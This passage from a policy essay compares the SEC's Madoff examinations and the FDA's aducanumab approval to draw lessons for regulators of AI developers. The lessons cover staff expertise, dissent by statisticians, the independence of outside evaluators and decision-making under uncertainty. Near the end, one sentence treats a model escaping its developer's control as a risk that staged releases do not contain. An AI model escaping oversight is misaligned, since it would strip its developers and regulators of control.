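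Dunn explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the advisory committee, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021). He wrote that the drug clearly reduced plaque, that the reduction was reasonably likely to help patients, and that the pathway existed for drugs whose benefit was still uncertain. The FDA also told Congress that it had relied on new data from two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, some of which had not been available in November. BioPharma Dive reported that another senior official, Peter Stein, accepted that the clinical evidence fell short of the usual standard but stressed that patients were "desperate for treatments that delay progression".

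The statisticians disputed the link between plaque and benefit. In Study 302, they found little or no correlation between how much plaque a patient lost and how that patient fared. The FDA's clinical pharmacologists replied that comparing individual patients can mislead, and that the standard method compares whole treatment groups. Their objection was reasonable, because trials randomly assign patients to groups but not to levels of plaque. But Study 301 posed a problem for the group comparison too, because its high dose removed plaque without helping patients. The head of the statistics office opposed any form of approval.

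As in other accelerated approvals, the FDA openly used the surrogate as a proxy, but it had poorly examined the assumption linking the surrogate to clinical benefit. Janet Woodcock, the acting commissioner, defended the approval by pointing out that the advisers had not voted on accelerated approval, according to Citeline's *Woodcock Attributes Aduhelm Approval Controversy To ‘Process Problems’*. This is true, but it also means the advisers never considered the question on which the approval depended. The internal council hadn't considered it either.

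The FDA then relied on the proxy even more by approving the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only people at an early stage. It told Congress that there was no reason to think the drug would bind to amyloid only in early disease. That addressed binding, but patients with advanced disease needed to know whether the drug would help them. The FDA narrowed the label a month after the approval, at Biogen's request.

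### What became of aducanumab

Three of the advisers resigned in protest, and several large hospitals declined to offer the drug. Biogen had priced it at $56,000 a year and later cut the price to $28,200. It sold only $3 million worth in 2021. In April 2022, Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, which had not established whether the drug worked.

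Later evidence gave the FDA's view of amyloid some support. In September 2022, Biogen and Eisai announced that lecanemab had slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people. Citeline's *Biogen’s Aducanumab Falls Hard At Panel Review* links to a later report that the FDA saw these data as vindicating its approach. But in November 2022, Roche's amyloid drug gantenerumab failed to slow decline in two trials. Whether removing amyloid slows decline may therefore depend on the drug and on how much plaque it removes, and lecanemab's success can't show that aducanumab worked.

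### Four kinds of expertise

The two cases show that "expertise" covers several different abilities, and that an agency can have some of them without the others.

An overseer needs to know the subject well enough to name the missing evidence. The SEC's teams often consisted entirely of lawyers, according to Cooley, and the staff on the 2006 investigation were confused about basic parts of Madoff's business. By contrast, employees at a firm that had invested with him worked out that the options exchange was too small for the trades he claimed, and that nobody could plausibly have taken the other side of them privately. Anyone who followed that reasoning would know to ask for the names of his trading partners. The FDA did have the expertise it needed, and its statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, said that the missing evidence was another trial.

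Statistical skill would have helped the SEC to judge Madoff's returns. An honest fund with a 70 percent chance of making money in any month would have about a 1.4 percent chance of making money 12 months in a row (0.7^12), yet in 1992 the SEC heard claims of many years without a single loss. The FDA did have skilled statisticians, and they challenged more than the dose explanation. Some of their colleagues had calculated that the positive results were very unlikely to be luck. The statisticians objected that this calculation overstated the evidence because it gave weight to extra outcomes chosen after the results were known.

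Investigative skill means checking a person's account against something that person doesn't control. SEC staff caught Madoff in contradictions, but asked him to explain them and believed him. In May 2006 he credited his returns to a perfect "gut feel" for the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized*. In the aducanumab case, investigators had to reconstruct how the FDA had reached its view, rather than catch a liar. The congressional staff counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year. The agency couldn't supply a complete list, and Biogen had kept the minutes of their joint working group.

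People who see a problem also need the authority to press it. At the SEC, an assistant director received the reply that Madoff's account had been inactive, but the examiners on the case testified that they never saw the reply. The FDA's statisticians stopped receiving invitations to the working group around October 2019, after they raised concerns. The neuroscience office then wrote a joint briefing document with Biogen for the advisory committee. The statisticians received a draft two or three days before their comments were due, and the FDA's own review found that the final version did not give their view equal weight. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the committee, called the presentation of the evidence "terrifically one-sided".

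An agency has to be able to overrule its statisticians, or one cautious office could block every decision. The senior officials who approved aducanumab heard the dissent and gave reasons for rejecting it. The advisers were in a worse position because the document they received played down the dissent. The FDA's review recommended writing such documents jointly with a company only when the agency's staff agree about the data.

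Kotz was considering a remedy for the SEC's mistake in which the agency would choose an examination's focus based on what the complaint requires, then find people with the skills to pursue it. The same rule would suit most overseers. It would have helped Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, who knew how to review procedures and spent too little time on the bank's losses.

### Who can check an AI developer

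An AI overseer may also favor tests that its staff can already run. Staff who can score a multiple-choice exam can measure what a model knows about viruses, but they need laboratory scientists to test whether the model helps a novice grow one. The EU's code of practice for AI developers singles out four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. If the AI Office divided its 40 or so safety staff evenly among these risks, about ten people would cover each one across all developers in the EU market.

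The office has a lead scientific adviser, who is meant to ensure the quality of its work on evaluating models. The adviser could do for the office what the statisticians tried to do at the FDA, but only if the adviser sees the evidence early and can put a disagreement on record. The AI Act also created a panel of independent scientists, who can send the office a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a serious risk. This lets a dissenting expert raise a concern without going through the officials handling the case.

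The office is also setting standards for the outside evaluators that developers use. In October 2026, it published a report on a July workshop where it had proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should know the relevant field, be skilled at evaluating models, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants from 19 organizations suggested clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence, and the office may still change its views.

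Such a score would help, but it is itself a proxy, because rating the evaluator doesn't show whether the evaluation answered the right question. A highly qualified, independent laboratory could still accept a contract to run only the easy test, so the overseer also has to read the instructions given to the evaluator.

Britain has focused more on running tests itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, employs researchers who test leading models, often before release. But it works through agreements with developers and has no legal power to demand access. The EU has that power but has difficulty finding enough people to use it well.

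Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell supported the November 2026 open letter calling for more capacity to check developers' statements. Uuk reports that the letter named developers' use of computing power and their evaluation results as examples of what to verify. Outsiders hold useful evidence about computing power, because cloud companies keep bills and chip makers keep delivery records. These are AI's closest equivalent to the trading records that the SEC failed to use. Evaluation results are harder to verify, because a developer often runs the tests on its own computers and nobody else has a copy. An overseer would need to examine the original transcripts or repeat the tests.

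### Experts from the industry

Many people who understand advanced AI have worked for the companies that build it, and may hope to work for them again. One of the UK institute's first research directors, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Critics can reasonably worry that such experts will share the industry's assumptions or go easy on former colleagues.

The two older cases suggest that excluding industry experts would be a mistake. Kotz investigated whether personal ties, including a romance between an SEC official and Madoff's niece, had protected Madoff. He found no evidence that they had influenced the examinations, and found inexperience and poor planning instead. Michael Gold, a non-voting member of the aducanumab committee who worked for the drug company AbbVie, made one of the clearest objections to the FDA's first question. He said he had "real serious issues"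 with separating two trials of identical design.

The risk remains, and the long collaboration between the FDA and Biogen shows that officials can move close to a company's view without ever having worked there. An overseer can reduce the risk by keeping staff off cases that involve a recent employer, and by assigning someone who did not help develop the evidence to argue against it. It can also ask experts from a rival company, as long as it takes the rival's own interests into account.

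### Access on the developer's terms

Outside evaluators often see only what a developer agrees to show them, and the developer may be able to veto publication. Anthropic had a veto in METR's early reviews but didn't use it. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may also fear losing access to the next model.

The AI Act offers a partial solution, because the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Their access would then come from the law instead of the developer's goodwill. But a company forced to cooperate may hand over only what the law requires, while a voluntary arrangement can let evaluators talk freely with the engineers. An overseer could reasonably rely on voluntary access for most of its work and use legal power when a developer withholds something that could change the decision. Where access remains limited, evaluators should at least publish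 what they asked for and didn't get.

### When nobody can answer the hard question

Insisting on the hard question can also do harm. People in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease in 2021 could not wait for another trial with a result due around 2030, because they would decline in the meantime. Nobody knows how to prove that a powerful AI model will never cause a catastrophe, so an overseer that demanded such proof would block every powerful model, including ones that could speed up medical research.

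Some questions that look unanswerable can be answered. The SEC could have learned whether Madoff was trading by sending a few letters. Before accepting that a question can't be answered, an overseer should therefore ask what evidence would answer it, how long that evidence would take to get and what it would cost. The overseer needs subject knowledge to judge this independently, because a company has an interest in describing an inconvenient test as impossible.

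When the question can't be answered, the overseer can still work out how much certainty the decision needs. In an invented example, releasing an AI model to everyone would bring a benefit of 10 but cause harm of 1,000 if the model proved dangerous. The release is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 1 percent (10 ÷ 1,000). If the best available evidence shows only that the chance is below 5 percent, that isn't enough to justify a full release. But a trial release to a small group, with a benefit of 2 and harm of at most 20, would be worthwhile at any chance below 10 percent (2 ÷ 20), so it could go ahead while researchers gather more evidence.

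This reasoning depends on being able to limit the harm. A small release does little to limit it if thieves could steal the model or the model could escape its developer's control, so the overseer would need separate evidence on those points. In practice the numbers would be rough guesses, but writing them down lets others challenge them, which is harder to do with a general statement that the benefits outweigh the risks.

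Accelerated approval is based on similar reasoning. Patients with no good treatment may sensibly accept a drug that might not work, but they should know what they are accepting. About 35 percent of patients on the high dose of aducanumab developed brain swelling visible on scans, compared with 3 percent on placebo, although most had no symptoms. Patients would face that risk even if the drug did not slow the disease.

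A temporary answer also needs an end date. The FDA gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete the confirmatory trial, more than eight years after approval, and the company dropped the drug before then for commercial reasons. If the FDA had set a shorter deadline and made the approval lapse automatically without a result, patients could still have tried the drug, and Biogen would have had a much stronger reason to find out whether it worked.
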